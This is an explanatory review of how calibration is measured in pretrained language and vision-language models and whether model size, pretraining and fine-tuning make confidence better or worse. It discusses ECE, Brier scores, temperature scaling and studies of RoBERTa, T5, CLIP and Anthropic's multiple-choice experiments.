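# Calibration of pretrained language and vision-language models, and how it varies with architecture and size

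## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. If a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right. Calibration matters when people use a model's confidence to decide how to act on its answers. For example, a doctor may accept a model's confident reading of a scan but recheck a doubtful one. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated, as when it is right 90% of the time but gives every answer 99% confidence.

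Researchers disagree about whether larger pretrained models are better or worse calibrated than smaller ones, and about how much architecture, pretraining data and later training affect calibration. The disagreement is partly about the models themselves and partly a result of how calibration is measured, which involves more choices than a single published error figure suggests.

### Pretrained models and their sizes

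Pretraining is the first, large training run, which uses general text or images paired with text. It gives a model broad knowledge of language or pictures but does not prepare it for a specific task. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In zero-shot use, the user gives the pretrained model a task without fine-tuning it on any examples of that task.

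RoBERTa is one of three models that come up often in the calibration literature. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, pretrained this text model to fill in masked words across more than 160GB of English, then fine-tuned it separately on each task. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and RoBERTa-large has 355 million. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, list RoBERTa-large at 335 million, probably because they leave out the about 20 million parameters that RoBERTa's larger vocabulary adds to its predecessor, BERT.

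T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, so it classifies a pair of sentences by writing a label word such as "entailment". Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) released it in five sizes in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, including T5-base with 220 million parameters and T5-large with 770 million. They mixed labelled tasks with general text in pretraining, so T5 had already been trained on some tasks before fine-tuning.

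OpenAI's CLIP was trained to match images with their captions on 400 million pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It can classify images zero-shot, given only the class names. Its base versions, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, have about 150 million parameters, and its large version, ViT-L/14, has 428 million (*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, 2022).

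The large version in each family therefore has roughly three times as many parameters as the base version. This is a narrow range, and all of these models are far smaller than current language models, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters. Findings about the base and large versions may not carry over to current models.

### Confidence, calibration and the reliability diagram

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being right. Most later studies take their formal definition of calibration from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*:

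P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. A model whose average confidence equals its average accuracy can still be miscalibrated if it is overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others.

This definition covers only the answer the model chose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) also describes a stricter definition, which requires the probabilities of all the other labels to be calibrated as well. The paper measures the weaker kind because it is more practical. The weaker kind is also the one that matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

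Researchers can't check the definition directly because confidence varies continuously. A finite test set may contain only one answer with a confidence of exactly 0.8137, and the accuracy of a single answer can only be 0 or 1. Researchers instead group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

A reliability diagram plots each group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, where average confidence exceeds accuracy, and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram can mislead because it does not show how many predictions each group contains. A large dip at a confidence of 0.4 may come from a dozen predictions, while thousands at 0.95 lie close to the diagonal.

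### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of predictions in a group, and N is the total.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. On 600 of them its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90. On the other 400 its confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.60. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The model is overconfident in both groups, so its mean confidence (0.85) exceeds its overall accuracy (0.78) by the same seven percentage points. Many papers would report this ECE as 7%.

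The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence of each prediction and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at the same confidence adds 0.9025. Studies of classifiers often use a version that sums the squared differences over all the labels, which changes the scale. Lower is better for both measures.

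These measures can rank sets of confidences differently. The table compares three sets for the same 1,000 answers, of which 780 are correct.

| Confidence on the 600 and on the 400 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70, as in the example | 0.07 | 0.156 |
| 0.90 and 0.60, matching each group's accuracy | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.78 on every answer | 0 | 0.172 |

The last row replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy, which gives a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to check. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a way to game the metric. A low ECE therefore does not mean that confidence is informative. The overconfident model in the first row does separate its safer answers from its riskier ones, and it has a better Brier score than the last row.

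The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not strictly proper. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a case in which a forecaster who reports the true probability of each event gets a worse ECE on a finite sample than one who reports the average every time.

This weakness also appears in ordinary experiments. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared five established methods of obtaining confidences from Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, on four classification datasets. Random confidences, included as a baseline, had an average ECE of 0.223, lower than four of the five methods. The paper also measured the chance that a right answer gets a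 higher confidence than a wrong one. Random confidences scored 0.48 on this measure, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, while the probability of the label word scored 0.62 despite its higher ECE of 0.283.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, which is a drawback when comparing models' calibration. In the example, 0.150 of the 0.156 would remain even if the confidence in both groups were corrected perfectly, because the model would still get 22% of its answers wrong and its confidence would not fully separate them from the correct ones. Only 0.0055 comes from miscalibration. A more accurate model will usually have a lower Brier score even if it is no better calibrated, so the two measures are most useful together.

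### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

A classifier produces a raw score for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the top label gets a probability of 20.1/23.8, or 0.84.

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before that step. At a temperature of 2 the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.63. At a temperature of 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

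Researchers choose the temperature using labelled examples that the model did not train on, picking the value that makes the correct labels most probable overall. Minderer and colleagues reserved a fifth of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for this step and measured calibration on the rest. The fitting takes a fraction of a second. When Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer image classifier on a dataset with 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

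The method fits only one number, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. It does remove average overconfidence or underconfidence, and Minderer and colleagues argue that this also makes it useful for comparing models, since general overconfidence can hide more lasting differences between them. The method assumes that the held-out examples resemble the data the model will later be used on. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that models often stay somewhat overconfident after the usual fitting, because it raises the probability of the correct label and lowers the confidence of a wrong answer only indirectly.

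Label smoothing is applied earlier, during training. Instead of putting all the probability on the right label, the training target gives that label slightly less and divides the rest evenly among the others. With four labels and a smoothing value of 0.1, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives as typical, the target is 0.925 for the right label and 0.025 for each of the others. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) that label smoothing keeps networks from becoming overconfident and improves their calibration.

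### Where the confidence comes from

The discussion so far takes a model's confidence as given. Researchers obtain it in at least six ways, and the choice depends partly on the kind of model and partly on how much of its internals the developer exposes.

- Classifier output. Fine-tuning a model such as RoBERTa usually adds a small classifier on top, which produces one score per label. The confidence is the highest probability after softmax.
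- Probability of a label word. T5 and other text generators answer by writing the label, so the confidence is the probability the model gave to that word. T5 can in principle write a word that is not a label at all, a problem that a fixed classifier cannot have.
- Image-text similarity. CLIP compares an image with a short text for each class, and softmax turns the similarities into probabilities.
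- Probability of an option letter. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher looks at the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next word and takes the highest. A relative of this method, P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) "True" is option A, and the probability of A serves as the confidence.
- A stated number. The prompt asks the model for its confidence, typically from 0 to 100, and the researcher divides by 100. Models can also express confidence in words like "probably", which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) converts into probabilities.
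- Agreement among repeated answers. The researcher asks the same question many times with some randomness switched on. If 15 of 20 answers match, the confidence in that answer is 0.75. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives this share as its formula for self-consistency, the usual name for the method.

These methods measure slightly different things. A label-word probability measures how likely the model is to produce that word next, which can be high even when the underlying judgement is unreliable. A stated confidence is generated text, so it can reflect patterns in how the model writes, such as repeating a few familiar numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

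Language models asked to state their confidence as a number often repeat a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six recent models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three question sets. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. When the prompt offered a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, every model's confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better, relative to how well it did on the questions.

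Confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers can be coarse too. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four samples per question, so their confidence scores could only be multiples of a quarter. A claim that a language model is well or badly calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the method used to measure confidence, since two studies of the same model can get different results just by using different methods.

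### How grouping changes the result

ECE depends on how the researcher groups the predictions. Equal-width groups each cover a confidence interval of the same width, such as 0.7 to 0.8, while equal-count groups each contain the same number of predictions. Xiao and colleagues used 10 equal-width groups in their study of fine-tuned language models, Guo and colleagues used 15, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-count groups.

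Groups that are too wide can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a group. Suppose a model makes 500 predictions with 0.72 confidence, of which 62% are correct, and another 500 with 0.78 confidence, of which 88% are correct. With ten equal-width groups, all of them fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero. With twenty groups, the same predictions are split at 0.75, and ECE is 0.10.

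If the groups are too small, noise raises the measured ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has an accuracy of about 80% in every group and is tested on 10,000 questions. With 10 equal-count groups, chance alone produces an ECE of roughly 0.01. With 100 groups, it produces about 0.03, because each group's accuracy is computed from only 100 answers. That increase of 0.02 is larger than the 0.009 difference between two sizes of one image classifier in Minderer and colleagues' study, measured after temperature scaling. The noise also varies with a model's accuracy, so it does not add the same amount to every model's ECE.

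The choice of groups can substantially change the ECE of a real model. Using the same answers and stated confidences from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Dai and Wang computed an ECE of 0.082 with 10 equal-width groups, 0.051 with 10 equal-count groups and 0.102 with 20 equal-width groups. The ECE is especially sensitive to grouping here because most of the stated confidences sit at a few values near the top of the scale, so a small shift in a boundary can move many predictions into a different group.

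Equal-count groups seem the safer default. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-count groups gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width groups, although the best number of groups depended on the size of the test set. No scheme removes the problem entirely, and researchers have not settled on one.

ECE values can be compared within a study, where every model goes through the same procedure, but not safely between studies. An ECE of 0.03 in one paper and 0.05 in another may differ only because the first used 10 groups and the second used 100. Even within a study, the number of groups can change which model looks better calibrated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which this happened. A careful study therefore repeats its comparison with other groupings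 and with a measure that doesn't use groups. Minderer and colleagues did both, and the relationships between their model families stayed largely the same under the Brier score.

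## The view that larger networks are worse calibrated

The view that size harms calibration began with image classifiers. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had reported in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the networks then in use. They compared LeNet-5, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet had a lower error rate, 28% against LeNet's 45%, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was more than three times LeNet's.

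### Depth, width and training habits

LeNet and the ResNet differ in many ways besides size, so Guo and colleagues also varied one property at a time. They trained ResNets of increasing depth with 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer, and ResNets of increasing width with 14 layers. ECE on CIFAR-100 rose substantially in both series, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

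Training methods had changed along with network size. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as earlier models had. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay lowered ECE, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers and speeds up training, had also become common. Adding it to a six-layer network made calibration worse while slightly improving accuracy, and changing the learning rate did not alter this. Guo and colleagues could not pinpoint why, and wrote that they could not claim causality for any of these factors.

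The table gives some of their results before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Training images | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
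| ImageNet | 1.3 million | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the ResNet has the higher ECE before a single-parameter correction and the lower ECE after it. Its original miscalibration was therefore almost entirely general overconfidence, which this kind of correction can remove.

### How a network becomes overconfident

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. With unlimited new data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so minimizing it should produce calibrated confidence. But the network trains on the same limited set many times, and a large enough network eventually reaches 100% accuracy on that set. The loss then keeps falling as the network's confidence approaches 100%. Raising the probability of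 a correct label from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network can do this without learning anything new about the images, by enlarging the scores it gives the labels, because softmax turns larger gaps between scores into more extreme probabilities.

The harm appears on new examples. Suppose a network chooses between two labels and has the same confidence in every answer. It gets every training example right but only 90% of test examples.

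| Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 90% | 9% |

The test loss rises because each wrong answer now adds 4.6 to the sum instead of 2.3, which outweighs the small gain on the right answers. Enlarging the scores is the reverse of temperature scaling, which helps explain why temperature scaling worked so well for Guo and colleagues. It cut the 110-layer ResNet's test loss on CIFAR-100 from 1.50 to 1.04, while LeNet's loss hardly changed.

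Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, followed this process in a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After 150 epochs, or passes through the training set, the average test loss began to rise. Misclassified images caused the whole rise, since the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. Test ECE rose over the same period. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if the weights grow without limit. This may be why weight decay helps, since it limits their growth.

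*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves, for the simpler case of a linear classifier that can separate its training data perfectly, that the weights keep growing with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In the same paper's experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between epochs 50 and 4,000, while loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18.

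Stopping training early to limit overconfidence can reduce accuracy. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version of their network with the lowest ECE on held-out data, its test error was significantly higher. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore get an overconfident network.

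Size matters in this account because a larger network can fit its training set more completely and reach a lower training loss. LeNet, which had 45% error on CIFAR-100, probably never reached the stage at which enlarging the scores would lower the loss.

The mechanism predicts that ECE rises with size only up to a point. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that networks are usually well calibrated on their own training data, and that the difference between test and training ECE stays below the difference between test and training error. If a network fits its training set perfectly and training continues indefinitely, its confidence approaches 100% on every input and its test ECE approaches its test error. A network that is 90% accurate would then have an ECE of about 10%, and a 95% accurate one about 5%. Once two networks reach this stage,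 the more accurate one should be better calibrated, even if it is larger.

Small networks can also be poorly calibrated on test data. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10. When they used the Muon optimizer, training ECE fell to nearly zero while test ECE stayed high. They attribute this to the unusually wide gaps Muon creates between the score of the correct label and that of the highest-scoring wrong label.

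### Parameters relative to examples

Theoretical work suggests that calibration depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of training examples. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of input features into a probability. They proved that without regularization (such as weight decay, which restrains the fit), it is overconfident even when the examples far outnumber the parameters and the model has exactly the right form. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples, so doubling the parameters or halving the data about doubles it.

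As the title suggests, Bai and colleagues meant to correct the usual explanation. Overparameterization (having more parameters than training examples) can't be the only cause of overconfidence if overconfidence also occurs without it. But their result still supports the broader claim that more parameters make overconfidence worse when the amount of data stays the same. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, and parameter count is a much cruder guide to how closely a deep network can fit its data than it is for the model in the proof.

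Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that when a model with more parameters than examples is trained to convergence on noisy labels, its loss on new data grows without bound and a constant calibration error remains. Stopping training at the right moment instead makes the calibration error shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. That moment depends on the true probabilities, so the proof does not give a practical stopping rule. They also showed that early stopping acts much like weight decay, which fits what Guo and colleagues saw in their ResNet.

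### The argument applied to language models

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to text in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They compared BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, with TextCNN, a simple convolutional network, after training both to sort articles into 15 of the 20 Newsgroups categories. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5% against 4.0%. On articles from the five categories left out of training, BERT gave wrong answers with high confidence.

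Kong and colleagues blamed overparameterization for poor calibration. They argued that language models need enormous capacity to absorb their pretraining text, and that fine-tuning then applies all of it to a small labelled dataset, which the model easily overfits. They cited the largest T5, which has about 11 billion parameters, as an example but did not test it.

Their results clearly show that fine-tuned BERT can be overconfident. Across six text classification datasets, the ECE of BERT-base averaged between 6.7% and 11.6%. The evidence that size was the cause is much weaker, because BERT and TextCNN also differ in architecture and pretraining, and the experiments did not include a larger BERT. If enlarged scores were the whole problem, temperature scaling should have removed more of BERT's ECE than it did. It removed only 30% to 60% on these datasets, compared with 92% for the 110-layer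 ResNet on CIFAR-100.

The explanation nevertheless became standard. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes high capacity as the general cause of miscalibration in modern networks. Recent work on large language models has a narrower focus, the number of parameters that fine-tuning can change. Many developers now fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank determines the number of parameters in the correction. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that a rank higher than the task needs makes overfitting worse when data are scarce, and they propose a method that switches off the surplus. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, likewise attribute overconfidence to fine-tuning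 on small datasets, and describe pretrained models as reasonably well calibrated beforehand. Their modified LoRA cut ECE by up to 84% in tests on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. If this narrower argument is right, a very large model fine-tuned with a small correction could be better calibrated than a small model whose weights were all fine-tuned.

### Predictions for base and large models

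The view predicts that if the base and large versions of a model are fine-tuned on the same examples for the same number of epochs, the large version will have higher ECE because it is more overconfident. The difference in ECE should be greatest with few labelled examples and many epochs, and it should shrink with stronger weight decay or earlier stopping. The large version should also need a higher temperature, and temperature scaling should remove most of the difference. The mechanism gives much less reason to expect a difference in zero-shot use, where there is no small labelled dataset to overfit.

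The main weakness of the view is that its evidence comes from small labelled datasets, where overfitting sets in early. Guo and colleagues had only 450 training images per class for CIFAR-100. Their deeper 152-layer ResNet, trained on the far larger ImageNet, had a third of the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, although its error rate was not much lower. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on about 7,000 to 22,600 examples, for up to 10 epochs. For one dataset of questions from Yahoo, they used only 2,000 of the 140,000 training examples in each category.

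Carrell and colleagues tested the effect of repeated data more directly, by training a small model to classify images as cars or trucks. When they trained it on 10,000 images for 100 epochs, it became overconfident and its test ECE ended close to its test error. When they trained it on a million different images, once each, its test ECE stayed at or below about 5%. The model was the same size and processed the same number of images in both cases, so its size alone cannot explain the overconfidence.

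Later image models also weaken the case for this view. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that Minderer and colleagues found a weaker link between capacity and miscalibration than Guo and colleagues had. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) conclude that models pretrained in a single pass over large datasets are often well calibrated, while miscalibration remains common when training repeats the same data. Fine-tuning usually repeats its data, so the view is most likely to hold for fine-tuned models.

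## The view that pretraining and scale improve calibration

Training a network many times over on a small dataset can make it overconfident. Researchers who hold that pretraining and scale improve calibration argue that pretraining avoids this problem, because a language model learns to fill in missing words or predict the next one over far more text than it can memorize. If 70% of the sentences that begin in a certain way continue with "the", the model's loss is lowest when it gives "the" a probability of 70%. A larger model can learn more of the patterns in the text, so its probabilities should come closer to the true frequencies.

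The argument also depends on calibration carrying over from predicting words to answering questions. A model may have well-calibrated probabilities for the next word in a newspaper article but poorly calibrated ones for the answer to an exam question. Most of the experiments test whether calibration carries over in this way, and they support the claim about pretraining more firmly than the claim about size.

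### Models with and without pretraining

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa with two smaller language-understanding models that had no such pretraining, Decomposable Attention (DA, 382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million). They list BERT and RoBERTa at 110 million parameters each. They trained every model on one dataset per task, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on a different dataset for the same task.

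In the inference task, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it predicts whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and the shifted data are pairs of tweets. In the commonsense task, it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The shifted data, HellaSWAG, contain examples built to mislead pretrained models. The table gives ECE, averaged over five training runs.

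| Task | Test data | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | In-domain (SNLI) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Inference | Shifted (MNLI) | 8.8% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| Paraphrase | In-domain (Quora) | 3.4% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Paraphrase | Shifted (Twitter) | 9.8% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| Commonsense | In-domain (SWAG) | 6.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Commonsense | Shifted (HellaSWAG) | 40.4% | 19.6% | 12.6% | 11.9% |

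Of the two models without pretraining, ESIM is larger and more accurate than DA but has higher in-domain ECE on all three tasks, which is the pattern Guo and colleagues saw in image classifiers. BERT and RoBERTa break this pattern, with more than 25 times as many parameters as ESIM but lower in-domain ECE on two of the three tasks. On shifted data, they were clearly better calibrated on inference and commonsense, but not on the tweets.

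RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, and its ECE was lower everywhere except on the tweets. Desai and Durrett credited this to RoBERTa's pretraining, which used more text, ran for more steps and hid different words on each pass. That is plausible, but they also fine-tuned RoBERTa with weight decay and BERT without it, and Guo and colleagues had found that weight decay lowers ECE. The ranking also changed with the test examples. On Desai and Durrett's development data, BERT had the lower ECE on both SWAG (2.5% against 3.0%) and HellaSWAG (2.2% against 5.7%).

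The comparison with DA and ESIM has a similar weakness, because those models differ from BERT in architecture as well as in pretraining. The study also provides no direct evidence on how size affects calibration among pretrained models, since it included no large versions.

Desai and Durrett's in-domain results for BERT are much better than those Kong and colleagues reported in the same year. The amount of labelled data may explain much of the gap. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned on about 74,000 to 549,000 examples for at most three epochs, while Kong and colleagues used far fewer examples and more epochs. If so, pretraining gives a model a good starting point that a short fine-tuning run on plentiful data largely preserves, but it does not protect the model from overfitting during fine-tuning.

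Desai and Durrett also tried to correct the remaining miscalibration. Temperature scaling brought the in-domain ECE of both models down to about 1%, using temperatures between 0.99 and 1.39. It hardly helped on HellaSWAG, where BERT needed a temperature of 3.6 and RoBERTa 2.8, because the temperature fitted on SWAG was close to 1. Label smoothing raised RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8% but lowered it on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1%, probably because it reduces confidence everywhere, including where confidence was already about right.

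### Larger models on question answering

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, compared T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, both as pretrained and as UnifiedQA, a version fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. They also fine-tuned two smaller models, BART and GPT-2 large, in the same way. The input was a question with its answer options, and a model's confidence in an option was its probability of generating that option's text, divided by the total for all the options. They calculated ECE over every option, not only the chosen one.

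| Fine-tuned model | Parameters | Accuracy, standard sets | ECE, standard sets | Accuracy, hard set | ECE, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.4 billion | 66.2% | 16.6% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 billion | 41.4% | 24.3% | not reported | not reported |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 76.9% | 9.5% | 43.7% | 22.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 81.6% | 6.7% | 47.9% | 17.5% |

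BART and GPT-2 differ from T5 in architecture and pretraining data, and GPT-2 large has a higher ECE than the smaller BART, so size is not the only influence on calibration. Comparing the two sizes of UnifiedQA is a better test of the effect of size, and the larger model is both more accurate and better calibrated. T5 without the question-answering step shows the same trend, although its ECE is above 20% at both sizes.

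Jiang and colleagues noted that this contradicts what Guo and colleagues had found for image classifiers. They argued that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 soon exhausts its data but a language model does not, so the language model's extra capacity goes into modelling the distribution of text and memorizing facts, which improves calibration overall. They did not test this explanation by varying the amount of pretraining text, so it remains a hypothesis.

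The advantage of the 11-billion-parameter model was also less consistent after correction. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned both sizes further to separate right options from wrong ones, then applied temperature scaling. The larger model still had a lower ECE on the standard sets (3.6% against 4.9%), but it had a higher ECE on the hard set (9.8% against 7.5%).

Jiang and colleagues support this view only cautiously. When they asked whether these models are well calibrated, their answer was "a relatively emphatic no", because the models gave most options a probability near 0 or 1. Part of the problem was that the probabilities depended on how an answer was phrased as well as on whether it was right. In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.04 to the correct answer, "devoted", but 0.94 to "dedicated". Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option lowered ECE on the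 hard set from 14.4% to 12.2%.

### Lettered options

A simpler way to remove the effect of wording is to label the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ask the model for a letter. DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), reported well-calibrated predictions on MMLU in this format. That result led Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic to try a range of multiple-choice formats. Their study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), became the main evidence for the view. They tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same kind of architecture and were pretrained on 850 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and none had post-training.

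The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY, LogiQA and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests contributed by many researchers. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, QuALITY tests reading comprehension and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE from the top answer to each question, using 10 groups with the same number of answers in each.

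In almost all cases, ECE fell as the models grew. The 52-billion-parameter model's reliability curves were close to the diagonal even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, which is hard for language models. Calibration was usually good when the prompt contained only the question, and it improved further when five solved examples were added. Such examples do not change the model's weights, so the improvement cannot come from fine-tuning.

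Calibration depended heavily on format. It was poorer with BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues argue that the model must be given the options before choosing, because otherwise its probability is spread over many ways of saying the same thing, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

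Evidence that calibration improves with size also comes from models other than Anthropic's. Kadavath and colleagues report that the BIG-bench collaboration had already found this trend in a wide range of models on its tasks.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models were calibrated only on tasks they found easy. They plotted ECE against accuracy for every BIG-bench task, after rescaling accuracy so that random guessing counted as zero, and found no noticeable correlation. Because the plot compares tasks rather than models of different sizes, it does not show whether larger models are better calibrated because they are more accurate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models state their confidence in words or numbers, that confidence hardly changes with model size, and ECE falls because accuracy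 rises towards it.

### "None of the above" and self-evaluation

A model can do well on lettered multiple-choice questions by picking the most plausible option, without judging whether any option is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help.

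Newer and larger models have the same weakness. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions, the largest with 671 billion parameters. When "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, accuracy typically dropped by 30% to 50%, regardless of model size. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. Replacing a wrong option instead had little effect. Tam and colleagues measured confidence only in GPT-4o mini. Its confidence fell by just three percentage points on average when "none of the above" was correct.

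Kadavath and colleagues had more success with a true-or-false format. They showed the model a question with one proposed answer, either the correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the answer was true. Calibration again improved with size, and the largest model was well calibrated here, apart from some overconfidence when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

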